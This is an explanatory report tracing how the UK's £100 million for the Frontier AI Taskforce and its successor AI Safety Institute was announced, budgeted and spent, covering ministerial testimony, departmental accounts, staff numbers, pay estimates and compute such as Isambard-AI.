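# How the UK Frontier AI Taskforce spent its £100m and what reached universities

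## The Taskforce and the ways a government can pay for research

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government team that began in 2023 to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Ministers launched it with £100 million and later said that no other country was putting as much into AI safety. A common view is that university research groups got almost none of this money as grants. Checking that requires knowing where the money went, but no full public breakdown has come to light. The evidence is scattered across press releases, testimony to Parliament, budget papers, accounts, contract notices and grant records, which cover different stages of a payment.

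The government raised the idea of a taskforce in March 2023, in a review of foreign and security policy. On 24 April, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, promised it £100 million of "initial start-up funding" in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. It was then called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. On 18 June, the government appointed the taskforce's first chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised him the "agility and delegated authority" of the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

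On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, with "frontier AI" meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In a progress report published the same day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it had been working for eleven weeks, which puts the practical start in late June. Hogarth had arrived about nineteen weeks before the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

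The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in the same month. According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the Institute took over the safety research and the evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Two other parts of the Taskforce's mission, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities, remained in DSIT as policy work. Ministers had announced the £100 million for the whole mission, so some of the money may have paid for work the Institute never did.

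The Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also lists a new "AI Taskforce", which is separate from the 2023 Taskforce.

### A team inside a ministry

The Taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but in accounting terms it was a team in DSIT. According to its progress report, the Accounting Officer, who answers to Parliament for how a department uses public money, was DSIT's Permanent Secretary, the ministry's most senior official. The Taskforce's spending would go into DSIT's annual accounts, under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department's spending. This did not change when the Taskforce became the Institute. At the Science, Innovation and Technology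 Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing on 13 December, Donelan told MPs that the Institute "is a part of the Department".

The delegated authority promised in June is compatible with ordinary spending controls, which also work by delegation. DSIT's *Accounting Officer System Statement 2024* (2024) explains that the Treasury agrees a department's budget totals and sets limits below which the Accounting Officer may commit money without specific approval. The Accounting Officer then passes authority down through directors general to directors and their deputies. A quick Taskforce decision still needed someone in that line with the power to make it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that gives most competitive government research grants to British universities, has its own board and accounting officer, although DSIT was its parent department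 at the time.

All this makes the Taskforce's money hard to trace from outside, and so does its small size relative to DSIT's budget. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2023-24* (2024) puts spending by DSIT and its associated bodies at around £13 billion in 2023–24, so even if the whole £100 million had been spent that year, it would have been less than 1% of the total. Ordinary budget revisions were larger than £100 million. HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2023-24* (2024) raised DSIT's limit for day-to-day spending by £124.9 million partway through the year and cut its capital limit by £472.5 million.

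At least some of the funding came from other departments' budgets. DSIT's memorandum on its 2024–25 budget (DSIT, 2024) mentions transfers from other departments to support the Prime Minister's announcement of April 2023, but gives no total. It also lists an increase of £6.5 million in contributions to the Institute from several departments. This is a change from the previous year's budget, not the Institute's whole budget. The increase appears under capital spending on "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", a heading worth £208.1 million, where readers could easily miss it. Parliament's rules require a department to put each budget under a single heading even when the spending serves several purposes.

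DSIT counts research and development as capital spending, alongside digital infrastructure, and keeps running costs in a separate day-to-day budget. A team that both runs an office and does research can therefore have costs in both budgets.

### Announced, budgeted, contracted, spent

On 24 April 2023 ministers announced that they intended to provide £100 million. Money is budgeted when the Treasury and Parliament agree to it. Departments ask Parliament for their year's spending in documents called Estimates, normally in the spring, and can ask for changes once before the year ends. For 2023–24 the Treasury presented the two sets on 18 May 2023 and 27 February 2024. Contracted money is what a department has legally bound itself to pay, often over several years. The outturn is what the department has spent by the end of the financial year, and auditors check it.

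The amount a government announces can differ greatly from the amount it spends. During 2024–25 DSIT gave back £539.0 million of its capital budget because several programmes needed less than expected. One of them was the AI Research Resource, the country's public AI computing facilities for researchers. According to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025), the department spent £735.5 million less than its Estimate that year. It also had £21.7 billion of long-term contracts it could not cancel, most of which it had yet to pay. None of these figures is about the Taskforce, but they are a reason not to treat an announced sum as spent.

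A contract's published value needs similar care, because it is commonly a ceiling or a forecast and the supplier may invoice for less. DSIT's November 2023 paper refers to the Taskforce's "2024 to 2025 funding", which suggests that ministers meant the £100 million to cover more than one financial year. If so, no single year's accounts could confirm or refute the figure, even if they listed the Taskforce's spending separately.

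### Five routes to a researcher

The most direct way for a government department to pay for research is to hire staff to do it. By September 2023 the Taskforce had recruited researchers with experience at companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft and at non-profit research groups. A secondment is a looser arrangement, in which someone moves temporarily to another body but keeps their original job. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who founded the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, joined the Taskforce on secondment. Yarin Gal's position does not fit clearly into either category. He joined as research director and kept his associate professorship at Oxford, and the Taskforce's announcement did not say who would pay for which part of his time.

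Under a contract, the department buys a specified service or piece of research from a supplier, which may be a company, a non-profit or a university. It can run an open competition or award the contract directly to a supplier it has already chosen. Under a research grant, the recipient largely designs the work and usually owns the results.

British universities are used to receiving grants, mostly through UKRI. One part of UKRI gives English universities block funding based partly on the assessed quality of their past research. UKRI's research councils award competitive grants to particular projects after peer review, in which other researchers judge the proposals. This system rests on the Haldane principle, which has roots in a 1918 report and holds that ministers may set broad priorities and budgets but researchers choose which projects to fund. UKRI still commits itself to the principle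 in *Our relationship with the government*.

The principle does not cover money that departments spend directly to inform policy, according to the UK government's *Higher Education and Research Bill* (2016) factsheet, which set out the plans for UKRI. On that reading, DSIT could choose academics itself and pay them for work it needed.

The last way is to give researchers access to compute, the processing power needed to train, run and study AI models, instead of money. Compute is so expensive that access to it can be worth more than a modest grant. The Taskforce worked with the data science team at 10 Downing Street to get compute for its own staff. Academics outside government had the prospect of using the AI Research Resource, which was funded separately. According to the April press release, around £900 million for a supercomputer and the research resource came on top of the Taskforce's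 £100 million, so a university group could get a lot of compute from the government without using any of the Taskforce's budget.

### Following £250,000

Suppose that in the summer of 2023 the government has £250,000 to spend on research, and a lecturer at a British university could find out how easily users can get a chatbot to break its safety rules. The times and terms here are typical, but a real agreement might differ.

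If DSIT hires the lecturer, the money covers salary, pension and other employment costs for perhaps two years. The university receives nothing and has a vacancy to fill.

Under a secondment, the lecturer stays on the university's payroll and DSIT refunds the cost. The university has lent out a member of staff and recovered the salary, but it can record £250,000 of income from government, which someone who sees only the total could mistake for research funding. Any gain to the university's own research comes later, from what the lecturer learned.

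Under a contract, DSIT specifies what it wants, such as a set of test prompts and a report by mid-October, and pays the university on delivery. A consultancy could win the same work, and might meet the deadline more easily if it has staff free.

A grant of £250,000 would pay a junior researcher for about two years and cover some equipment and overheads. A lecturer would write the proposal and could usually change the project's direction if early results suggested a more interesting one.

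If the £250,000 is given as compute, it is only a notional value, equal to the price of renting the same processor time commercially. It can't cover the lecturer's salary, which still has to come from another source.

| Route | Who picks the question | Who owns the result | Time to arrange | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | The department | The Crown | Weeks to months, including security checks | A share of a department-wide pay total |
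| Secondment | The department, within terms the home employer accepts | Depends on the secondment agreement | Weeks, if the home employer is willing | Often just an announcement, with no sum |
| Contract | The department, in its specification | Depends on the contract; the department at least gets the right to use the work | Weeks for a direct award, months for an open competition | Usually a notice with the supplier's name and the value |
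| Research grant | The researcher, within the funder's theme | Usually the university | Often many months, because of peer review | Usually an entry with the university, the project and the sum |
| Compute | The researcher, within the access rules | Usually the researcher's university | Short if a machine is running and has rules for access | The cost of the facility, perhaps with a list of projects |

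The condition in the table applied in practice to compute. In December 2023 Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a facility in Cambridge would start running within weeks and the Bristol part of the AI Research Resource would start the following summer. DSIT was still working out who would get access and how.

Grants and contracts are much easier to trace than pay because their records normally name the recipient and the sum. DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) has entries for staff numbers and costs, temporary staff and off-payroll workers, but these cover the whole department, in which the Taskforce was one team among many. Hogarth, the chair, took no salary, so the pay figures would not include him.

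Finding no record of a payment is stronger evidence for some funding routes than for others. If UKRI's grant records show no award to a university for a given project, UKRI probably made none. But DSIT might still have paid the university by refunding a secondee's salary, or through a contract whose notice it withheld on security grounds. The university might also have been a subcontractor, and public notices normally name only the main supplier.

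## What ministers and the chair said the £100m was for

When ministers announced the £100 million in April 2023, they talked mostly about getting AI into use. They promised "sovereign" capability in foundation models, which usually means not depending on foreign suppliers, and wide adoption of the models by public services and businesses. Ministers thought AI could speed up diagnosis in hospitals and free up teachers' time, and they cited research suggesting that broad adoption might triple national productivity growth. They also promised work on safety, partly because people would not adopt systems they didn't trust.

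Only one sentence of the announcement dealt with how the Taskforce would use the money. Ministers said it would invest in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", which would create opportunities for innovation in Britain. By procurement they apparently meant buying AI systems or services for the public sector, and they expected the first pilots within six months. They also wanted the Taskforce to help direct the much larger sum for compute announced in the March Budget, but they did not mention research grants.

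A month later, an MP asked what the government was doing to support research into large language models and their development. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer on behalf of DSIT, Scully (2023) cited the £100 million and said the Taskforce was responsible for accelerating the UK's capability. At that point, a university group working on language models could reasonably have seen the Taskforce as a possible source of support.

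### The turn towards frontier risk

In June, the UK government moved safety research to the top of its list of aims when it announced Hogarth's appointment. The research was part of a wider effort to develop foundation models safely and take advantage of them. By September, the emphasis was on risk. Ministers told Parliament that the new name, Frontier AI Taskforce, explicitly acknowledged the body's role in evaluating risk at the frontier, according to *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee.

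The Taskforce still had its older aims, though. In a written answer of 28 September, *Artificial Intelligence*, Viscount Camrose (2023), the minister for AI, said it would support the safe development and deployment of foundation models in the public and private sectors, and would evaluate the risks of the most advanced ones. He also said the Taskforce was not competing with AI companies to build frontier models, so "sovereign capability", the term used in April, did not mean that the Taskforce would build a British rival to ChatGPT's most advanced successors.

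Hogarth had given his own account of the change on 12 September, in evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said the Taskforce's core objective was state capacity, meaning people inside government who understood the technology well enough to test it. Private companies had built most of the leading models and were checking the safety of their own products. He said his instructions were to build a research team quickly and help ministers work out what guardrails the technology needed.

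Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, asked whether this meant the Taskforce was working on risks rather than opportunities. Hogarth denied it and called the matter "a sequencing challenge". People in the field were warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he wanted to deal with those first while building up other areas. The Taskforce also faced a deadline, with the AI Safety Summit seven weeks away.

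His explanation is plausible for the summer of 2023, but the Taskforce never reached the second step of that sequence as a single body. The government moved the work on opportunities elsewhere in November. Later that month Camrose accepted in front of the same committee that the emphasis had shifted towards safety since the government's March policy paper on AI regulation, and he attributed much of this to the work of building the Institute and holding the summit. The committee concluded in its 2024 report that the government's attention was moving too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes safety. Angela McLean, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, had told the committee that she thought the work was still balanced even if the public rhetoric had changed. The committee found some support for her view in other programmes, including UKRI's funding for university research and a scheme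 to help businesses adopt AI. But those programmes had their own money, so they are little evidence of how the £100 million was used.

### "Primarily" on recruiting

At the September hearing, Harding asked Hogarth how he intended to spend the money. Hogarth said he would spend it primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers into government. They would build what was needed to assess risks, apply AI to public services and keep the country at the front of the technology. In his account, the same hiring therefore served all the aims that ministers had announced in April.

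Harding was not satisfied, and said that she knew AI researchers were expensive but "£100 million does buy you quite a lot of them". Hogarth asked how many she thought he should have. When she and the chair, Baroness Stowell, asked for the current number, he said he had ten with real frontier expertise and would hire many more. He said recruits were turning down offers of ten times the pay from private companies.

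A rough calculation supports Harding. If each researcher cost the government £200,000 a year, including pension, equipment and office space, £100 million would pay for 250 researchers for two years. Hogarth's remark about private-sector pay explains why hiring was difficult, but not how it could use up the budget. If anything, the remark makes that harder to explain, because a team on government salaries spends money much more slowly than a company competing for the same people.

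A few minutes later, Stowell said she assumed Hogarth was not suggesting that the whole £100 million would go on salaries. "I am just telling you what we have spent it on so far", he replied, adding that for eleven weeks the Taskforce had mainly been bringing researchers into government.

Harding had asked about plans, so Hogarth's "primarily on recruiting" sounded like a plan for the whole £100 million. His answer to Stowell later that afternoon limited the phrase to one summer, when the Taskforce had barely started and most of its other costs were presumably still to come. Quoting him as saying that the £100 million was mainly for salaries leaves out that qualification. He did not say what share of the money would eventually pay for compute, outside evaluators or university research.

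Stowell also asked whether the public would get anything beyond a policy framework. Hogarth said he would judge the project a success if the average British person felt safer and saw some concrete benefit in daily life. He thought both goals required technical experts working alongside civil servants.

In his answer to Stowell, Hogarth mentioned universities as places to recruit from. The Taskforce had been trying to persuade people to leave jobs at academic institutions and AI companies. Spending on recruitment could therefore mean that a university group lost a colleague. Hogarth didn't rule out paying universities for research, but he didn't mention it as a use of the money.

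### How many years the £100m had to last

In 2023, people who followed AI policy closely disagreed about whether the £100 million was to be spent over one year or five. The April announcement gave no period, and neither did Camrose's written answer in September, which described the money only as start-up funding.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the September hearing that Hogarth represented a £100 million investment over five years, which he thought was small beside UKRI's budget of around £7 billion a year. Spread evenly, the investment would be £20 million a year. Lawrence had sat on the AI Council, a group of outside experts that advised the government until 2023, so he was better placed than most to know, but he gave no source for the five-year period. Hogarth, a witness at the same session, did not address the figure when he next spoke, but the committee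 had moved on to another subject by then, so his silence is weak evidence of agreement.

The Institute's founding paper referred to the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding, which suggested a shorter period. In it, DSIT promised to continue that funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade if the Institute could show it still needed the money, but did not give the amount. The sentence before this promise mentioned the initial £100 million, so a reader could easily have concluded that the Institute would get that much every year.

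Harding seems to have read it that way. When Camrose gave evidence on 28 November, she said she thought the Institute had £100 million a year. She asked how much of it the government had spent so far that year, on what, and what the rest was for. Camrose corrected the figure to about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day. He did not say how much the government had spent. He said the money went mainly on people, including the outside experts the Institute dealt with, and also on compute and a highly secure place to work. He offered to send a more detailed breakdown in writing, and Harding asked in particular for the split between people and capital or compute costs.

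Camrose wrote to Stowell on 8 December, and Parliament published the letter a month later as *Letter to the Chair from Viscount Camrose* (Camrose, 2024). The committee drew on it in its report. The government had allocated the £100 million across two financial years, 2023–24 and 2024–25, with a budget of £35.5 million for the first. That leaves £64.5 million for the second, which matches the "about £65 million" that Camrose had mentioned ten days before the letter. The second-year figure is also the amount that the government promised in the founding paper to continue each year.

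Lawrence's five-year figure was wrong, or at least does not describe the budget the government had set by December 2023. The two-year figure comes from the responsible minister and fits what DSIT had published a month before. The figures are consistent with each other, but they all came from DSIT, and nobody outside the department had checked them. The £64.5 million is the result of a subtraction and does not appear as a published budget line.

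The financial year ends in March, so the Taskforce and then the Institute had until the end of March 2025 to spend the £100 million. Five years would have been enough time to set up a grant competition, wait for peer review and pay for three-year projects. Two years left much less room for that, especially as the first was already well under way when Hogarth started.

On 13 December, Donelan and DSIT's Permanent Secretary, Sarah Munby, answered questions from MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about the Institute's leadership, testing and future remit, but they did not give yearly figures for the £100 million. The closest thing to a public year-by-year breakdown is therefore one budget figure, which a Lords committee reported from a minister's letter, and the remainder after subtracting it from the total.

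Camrose's letter also partly answered Harding's question about the split between people and computers. About 86.6% of the £35.5 million (roughly £30.7 million) was capital and 13.4% (roughly £4.8 million) was resource, the Treasury's word for day-to-day spending. These categories do not separate people from computers. The committee noted that resource spending typically includes salaries and administration, but DSIT's capital spending includes research and development, so much of the researchers' pay could have been counted as capital. If all pay had come from resource spending, it could have taken up no more than a seventh of the first year's budget, which would be hard to reconcile with Camrose's statement that the money went principally on people.

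According to the committee's summary, Camrose said most of the spending would be on safety research, covering staff costs, infrastructure and "contractual arrangements". The April announcement had also included infrastructure, but it had listed purchases for public services instead of contracts. The contracts could include payments to universities, but Camrose did not promise any.

### The division of November 2023

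The government split the Taskforce's mission on 2 November, leaving the work on public services and British capability with DSIT's policy teams, but did not say what would happen to the money. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Stowell the same day, Donelan (2023) set out the Institute's purposes but gave no sums. The founding paper did not explain whether the £100 million would follow the research team or be divided like the mission.

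The budget figures suggest that the £100 million went to the Institute with the team. The Lords committee described both the £35.5 million for 2023–24 and the wider £100 million as the Institute's money. If the Institute had £35.5 million in the first year and around £65 million in the second, those sums account for the full £100 million and leave nothing for the policy teams. DSIT had also counted the full £100 million as AI safety funding when it claimed in the founding paper to be providing more than any other country. It could hardly have done so if it had meant to spend a large part on chatbots for public services.

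The Taskforce could still have spent some money on the other aims. The financial year had begun in April, seven months before the split, and Camrose said the Taskforce included civil servants as well as researchers. Some of those officials may have worked on public services or British capability, and their pay might have come from the first year's budget. At least some preparation for such work had taken place. Lawrence told the Lords that he had chaired a group for DSIT that suggested projects to the Taskforce, such as working closely with staff at call centres that handle the public's dealings with government. It is unclear whether the Taskforce paid for any of these projects. The pilots that ministers had promised in April were due by late October, about a week before the Institute took over.

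After the split, the April aims seem to have relied on other budgets. Stowell asked Camrose in November whether the government was considering a sovereign large language model. Camrose saw advantages in principle but wanted to wait for evidence, and said the government's investment in compute kept the option open. Ministers had just added £500 million to that investment, which was separate from the Taskforce's money. For public services, Donelan told MPs in December, within weeks of the founding paper, that the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street had set up an "Enterprise Incubator Unit". The unit was outside DSIT and was hiring its own staff, though DSIT would support it with expertise.

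The policy teams probably kept little or none of the £100 million, apart from whatever the Taskforce had already spent on their part of the mission. In April, when ministers were talking about faster diagnosis and drug discovery, a university research group interested in medical uses of language models might have hoped for support from the Taskforce. By December the same money was for safety research, and the group would have had to seek funding from UKRI or a health funder.

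### From a priority to a payment

Public statements are good evidence of what ministers and Hogarth wanted. Hogarth told peers that he was putting national security risks and recruitment first, and because he ran the Taskforce, those decisions were largely his to make. Two months later, Camrose listed people before compute and premises. The Taskforce was probably spending most of its effort on these priorities.

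The same statements are poor evidence of who received money. Camrose's "external experts" might have been academics on university contracts, staff of private testing companies or individual consultants. When Harding asked how much the government had spent that year, she was given an annual budget instead of a spending total. A letter followed, from which the committee reported another budget.

Ministers also used "invested" loosely. On 13 December Donelan told MPs that Britain had invested more than any other nation in AI safety. The founding paper had based the same claim on the £100 million, but nearly two-thirds of it was for a financial year that had not yet begun.

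## What accounts and staffing figures show about pay and compute

The outturn tables in DSIT's audited accounts for 2023–24 do not show whether the Taskforce spent its budget. The tables follow the headings of the Estimates, and none of those headings is for the Taskforce or the Institute.

The closest heading is "Support for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors", where the Treasury recorded changes to the Taskforce's budget. DSIT spent about £227 million under this heading in 2023–24, made up of £115.7 million in day-to-day spending and £111.1 million in capital. The heading also covered cyber security and emergency alerts. The Taskforce and the Institute had a budget of £35.5 million for the year, equal to about 16% of that total, but nobody outside DSIT can tell how much of it they spent.

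DSIT spent £22.9 million less capital under the heading than Parliament had approved, and some of that underspend may have been the Taskforce's. In its commentary on the year, DSIT attributed most of its overall capital underspend of £244.5 million to three programmes, including a supercomputer for the Met Office. It did not mention the Taskforce, but it had little reason to, because the Taskforce's whole budget for the year was less than the smallest of the three underspends, £47.4 million.

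The National Audit Office's *An Overview of the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2024) lists the Institute as one unit in a large group, alongside AI policy, cyber security and digital infrastructure, but gives no figure for it. No written answer or freedom-of-information release showing actual spending by the Taskforce or the Institute has been found either.

### Contributions from seven other budgets

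The revised Estimates that HM Treasury presented in February 2024 list the Taskforce as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a name the government had dropped more than five months earlier. They record transfers to it from seven other budgets. The Department for Work and Pensions gave £6 million, HM Revenue and Customs £4 million and the intelligence agencies £3.75 million. The transport, foreign and environment departments gave £2 million each, and the culture department gave £500,000.

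These transfers total £20.25 million. If all of it counted towards the £35.5 million for 2023–24, other departments supplied 57% of the first year's money. The split between day-to-day and capital money fits this reading fairly well. The transfers included £4.5 million of day-to-day money, close to the budget of about £4.8 million implied by Camrose's letter to the Lords committee. The other £15.75 million was capital, about half of the capital budget he described. A good part of the £100 million was therefore probably money that other departments already had.

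The two largest contributors run the benefits and tax systems, so they may have hoped for the AI tools for public services that ministers promised in April 2023. By the time the revised Estimates came out, the Institute had taken over from the Taskforce and work on those tools had moved elsewhere.

The Estimates also show that DSIT gave up £10 million of the Taskforce's capital budget for 2023–24 through Budget Exchange, which lets a department hand back money it does not expect to need before the year ends, normally in return for the same amount the following year. By that winter, then, DSIT expected the Taskforce and the Institute to spend £10 million less in 2023–24 than it had once planned.

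It is unclear whether Camrose had already allowed for the £10 million in the £35.5 million figure he gave in December, between the original and the revised Estimates. If he had, the earlier plan was £45.5 million; if not, the revised budget was £25.5 million. The total could have stayed at £100 million in either case, because the £10 million would have moved into 2024–25. Since the department was handing money back, a lack of funds is unlikely to explain anything the Taskforce left out in its first year, including university research.

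### The summit's separate bill

The two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park cost DSIT £27.7 million in 2023–24, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request. That is equal to nearly four-fifths of the year's budget for the Taskforce and the Institute. Taskforce researchers gave demonstrations at the summit, but this does not show that the Taskforce's £100 million paid for it.

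No source includes the summit in the £100 million, and the budget figures make it unlikely that the Taskforce paid for it. Security, catering and venue hire are day-to-day costs, and the Taskforce and the Institute had less than £5 million for day-to-day spending that year. The revised Estimates also have an entry for the summit alone, a transfer of £562,000 to the culture department. Charging the whole summit to the Taskforce's budget would have left £7.8 million for everything else.

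DSIT answered the request within 18 days, so it can evidently work out the cost of a single activity when asked, even if its accounts don't show that cost.

### From one researcher to more than 30

Staff numbers are much better documented than spending. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was advising the Technology Secretary, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). On 12 September Hogarth told peers that he had ten. A later written answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, put the number at 14. It uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, so it must date from after 7 September, and probably from before the Institute took over in November.

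In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported 23 technical researchers in early February and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May the Institute had more than 30.

| Date | Researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | 10 | 50 |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | – |
| November 2023 | – | 150 |
| January to February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
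| May 2024 | More than 30 | – |

The counts may not cover exactly the same people. The ten people Hogarth counted in September were those he considered to have real frontier expertise, while "technical researchers" could include engineers who build testing software. Two senior researchers had also returned to other work by February, so DSIT had employed more researchers in total than any single count shows.

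The right-hand column shows the total years that the Taskforce's researchers had spent working on frontier AI, which Hogarth called its "core KPI" (key performance indicator). This is a reasonable sign of expertise, since a government team with three years of experience between its members could hardly have challenged an AI company's claims about its own products.

The total years of experience are almost useless as a guide to cost, because someone with ten years of experience does not earn ten times as much as someone with one. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as a research director in early 2024, had worked in machine learning for eight years. Hiring him would add about eight years to the total, the same as hiring four people with two years each, but the second option would mean paying four salaries. A professor working one day a week could add more years than either option and cost less.

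Counting combined years of experience can also make a team appear to grow faster than it did. The technology trade association techUK (2024) summarised the second progress report as saying that the Taskforce had tripled the capacity of its research team. Combined experience rose from 50 years to 150 between September and November, but the number of researchers probably did not triple, since there were ten in September and only 23 the following February. Someone who took "tripled" to mean three times as many salaries would overestimate the pay bill.

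### How much research pay could have cost

Headcounts and months of work give a rough upper limit on research pay in 2023–24 if every assumption errs on the high side. This estimate assumes that the Taskforce had ten researchers from July to September, although hiring them took most of the summer. It then assumes 23 from October to January, although there were only 14 for part of the autumn, and it assumes 30 in February and March. The total is 182 months of work, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person.

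DSIT's accounts limit how high the salaries can have been. Its highest-paid director earned between £195,000 and £200,000. Only three employees earned more, and the highest pay in the department was £364,000. An upper estimate can assume that all three were Taskforce researchers who started on 1 July at £364,000 a year, and that every other researcher earned £200,000. Employers also pay pension contributions, which were at most 30.3% of pay in the main civil service scheme, and National Insurance at 13.8%. Together, these add 45% to each salary, rounded up.

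On these assumptions, research pay for the year comes to £4.9 million. The table also shows a more realistic estimate, in which each researcher earns £110,000, and an even more extreme one, in which all 30 researchers started on 1 July. A salary of £110,000 was the top of the lowest pay band for DSIT's senior civil servants and about twice the department's median pay.

| Assumptions | Research pay, 2023–24 | Share of the £35.5m budget | Share of the £100m |
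|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount rises in steps, salaries of £110,000 | £2.4m | 7% | 2% |
| Headcount rises in steps, highest possible salaries | £4.9m | 14% | 5% |
| 30 researchers from 1 July, highest possible salaries | £7.1m | 20% | 7% |

The Taskforce also employed civil servants who organised the work, bought services and dealt with companies. Their number is uncertain, but they cost much less than the researchers. DSIT and its agencies spent an average of about £87,000 a year on each member of staff, based on the staff costs and numbers in the accounts. If the Taskforce had two civil servants for every researcher, or 60 in total, they would have cost £3.9 million over nine months. Adding this to the most extreme estimate gives £11 million, less than a third of the year's budget.

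This limit could be too low, because contractors can charge high daily rates without appearing among DSIT's best-paid employees. But the whole core department used only 37 contractors on £245 a day or more during the year, and they cannot all have worked for the Taskforce. The limit also leaves out people on loan from other organisations who were not on DSIT's payroll, but the whole department had only 23 of them at the end of March 2024. Recruitment would add further costs. These additions seem unlikely to double the total, let alone bring it near £35.5 million.

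Ministers meant the £100 million to cover a second year too. If the Institute had 60 researchers, the top of its target, for the whole year from April 2024 to March 2025, with the same pay limits and two other staff per researcher, research pay would be about £18 million and pay for other staff about £10 million. Even with the most extreme figures for the first year, the two-year total would be just under £40 million.

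So pay could not have used even half of the £100 million unless salaries rose far above these limits in the second year. Most of the money had to go on something else or remain unspent.

### Compute for the Taskforce's own researchers

Compute could have taken much of the rest, because spending on it can grow much faster than a team can hire. The Taskforce sought compute with the data science team at 10 Downing Street. If that team shared systems it already had, the cost fell outside DSIT's budget, but if the Taskforce rented processors from a cloud company, the bill would normally go to DSIT and count against the £100 million. In November 2023, Camrose listed compute among the uses of the Institute's money, so DSIT was probably paying for some by then, but he gave no sum.

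The amount of compute a team needs depends on its research. To evaluate a company's model, testers mostly send it prompts, and the model runs on the company's processors. Testers need more compute of their own to run an openly available model, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, or study its inner workings.

If renting one specialised chip cost £3 an hour, running a hundred chips day and night for six months would cost £1.3 million, less than the realistic estimate for research pay. A thousand chips would cost £13 million, more than the most extreme estimate for all staff. The price is only an illustration, but the example shows that a few decisions about experiments could affect spending more than all the year's hiring.

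The first year's capital budget of about £30.7 million could have covered a bill of that size. But it also had to cover contracts with outside evaluators and perhaps some of the work on secure premises. If the £10 million that DSIT handed back also came out of this budget, only about £20 million was left for all of this.

### Who paid for Isambard-AI

The government's most visible spending on AI compute went to two universities. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI supercomputer and Cambridge's smaller one, Dawn, made up the first phase of the AI Research Resource. UKRI expected them to increase the country's AI supercomputing capacity at least thirty-fold (*£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*).

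The Taskforce's £100 million almost certainly did not pay for them. The first phase alone cost three times the Taskforce's entire funding, and when ministers launched the Taskforce, they described the roughly £900 million for compute as additional to that funding.

DSIT's later memorandum on the 2024–25 budget also listed support for the AI Research Resource at Bristol separately from the transfers for the Taskforce. In 2025–26, DSIT held the programme's money under its own budget headings and intended to move it during the year, presumably to UKRI. The money for Isambard-AI therefore came from the government's ordinary science budget, which DSIT and UKRI managed between them.

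In its 2024–25 memorandum, DSIT wrote that it had "absorbed" the support for Bristol within existing budget limits, meaning it covered the cost without extra money from the Treasury. It did not say which programmes the money came from. An underspend by the Institute could in principle have helped, but no source suggests that it did.

According to techUK, the Taskforce supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI. This support was more likely technical advice than money, since the Taskforce had recruited people who knew what large AI experiments require and who expected to use the machine themselves.

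Other government compute was also outside the Taskforce's budget. In the revised Estimates for 2023–24, HM Treasury moved £33.2 million for "R&D Compute" from DSIT's science and research budget to the intelligence agencies. That is almost as much as the Taskforce and the Institute had for the whole year. The entry does not describe what the agencies bought, and nothing links it to the Taskforce, but it is another reason not to assume that the £100 million paid for all of the government's AI compute.

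### A supercomputer at a university

The government money for Isambard-AI was for building and running a machine for users across the country. Researchers at Bristol could not spend it on salaries for their own projects, as they could with a research grant, and a safety group in Edinburgh might benefit as much from the machine as one in Bristol. If Bristol's accounts record the money as income from government, they could make the university appear to have gained more from AI safety policy than it did.

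DSIT funds other facilities on the same principle. Diamond Light Source, the national synchrotron in Oxfordshire, produces intense X-rays that scientists from many institutions use to study materials and proteins. Its budget would not count as a grant for protein research, although protein researchers benefit from it.

Isambard-AI was also for research other than safety. When UKRI announced the first phase, Donelan spoke of scientific discovery and opportunities for academia and industry, as well as safety. A university group that wanted to test the safeguards of language models could therefore have to compete for computing time with groups working on drugs or the climate. It might get a generous allocation, depending on the access rules and other groups' requests.

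Access to compute gives the AI Security Institute an advantage in this competition. Its website advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute, in the AI Research Resource and in exascale supercomputers, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. The £1.5 billion is the price of the machines, not the value of the Institute's time on them. In its fourth progress report, the AI Safety Institute described the same sum as the government's investment in computing for both government and academia. Adding all of it to the Institute's budget or to a total for university research would greatly exaggerate either figure. If the Institute pays nothing for its time on the machines, its research costs the public more than its budget suggests.

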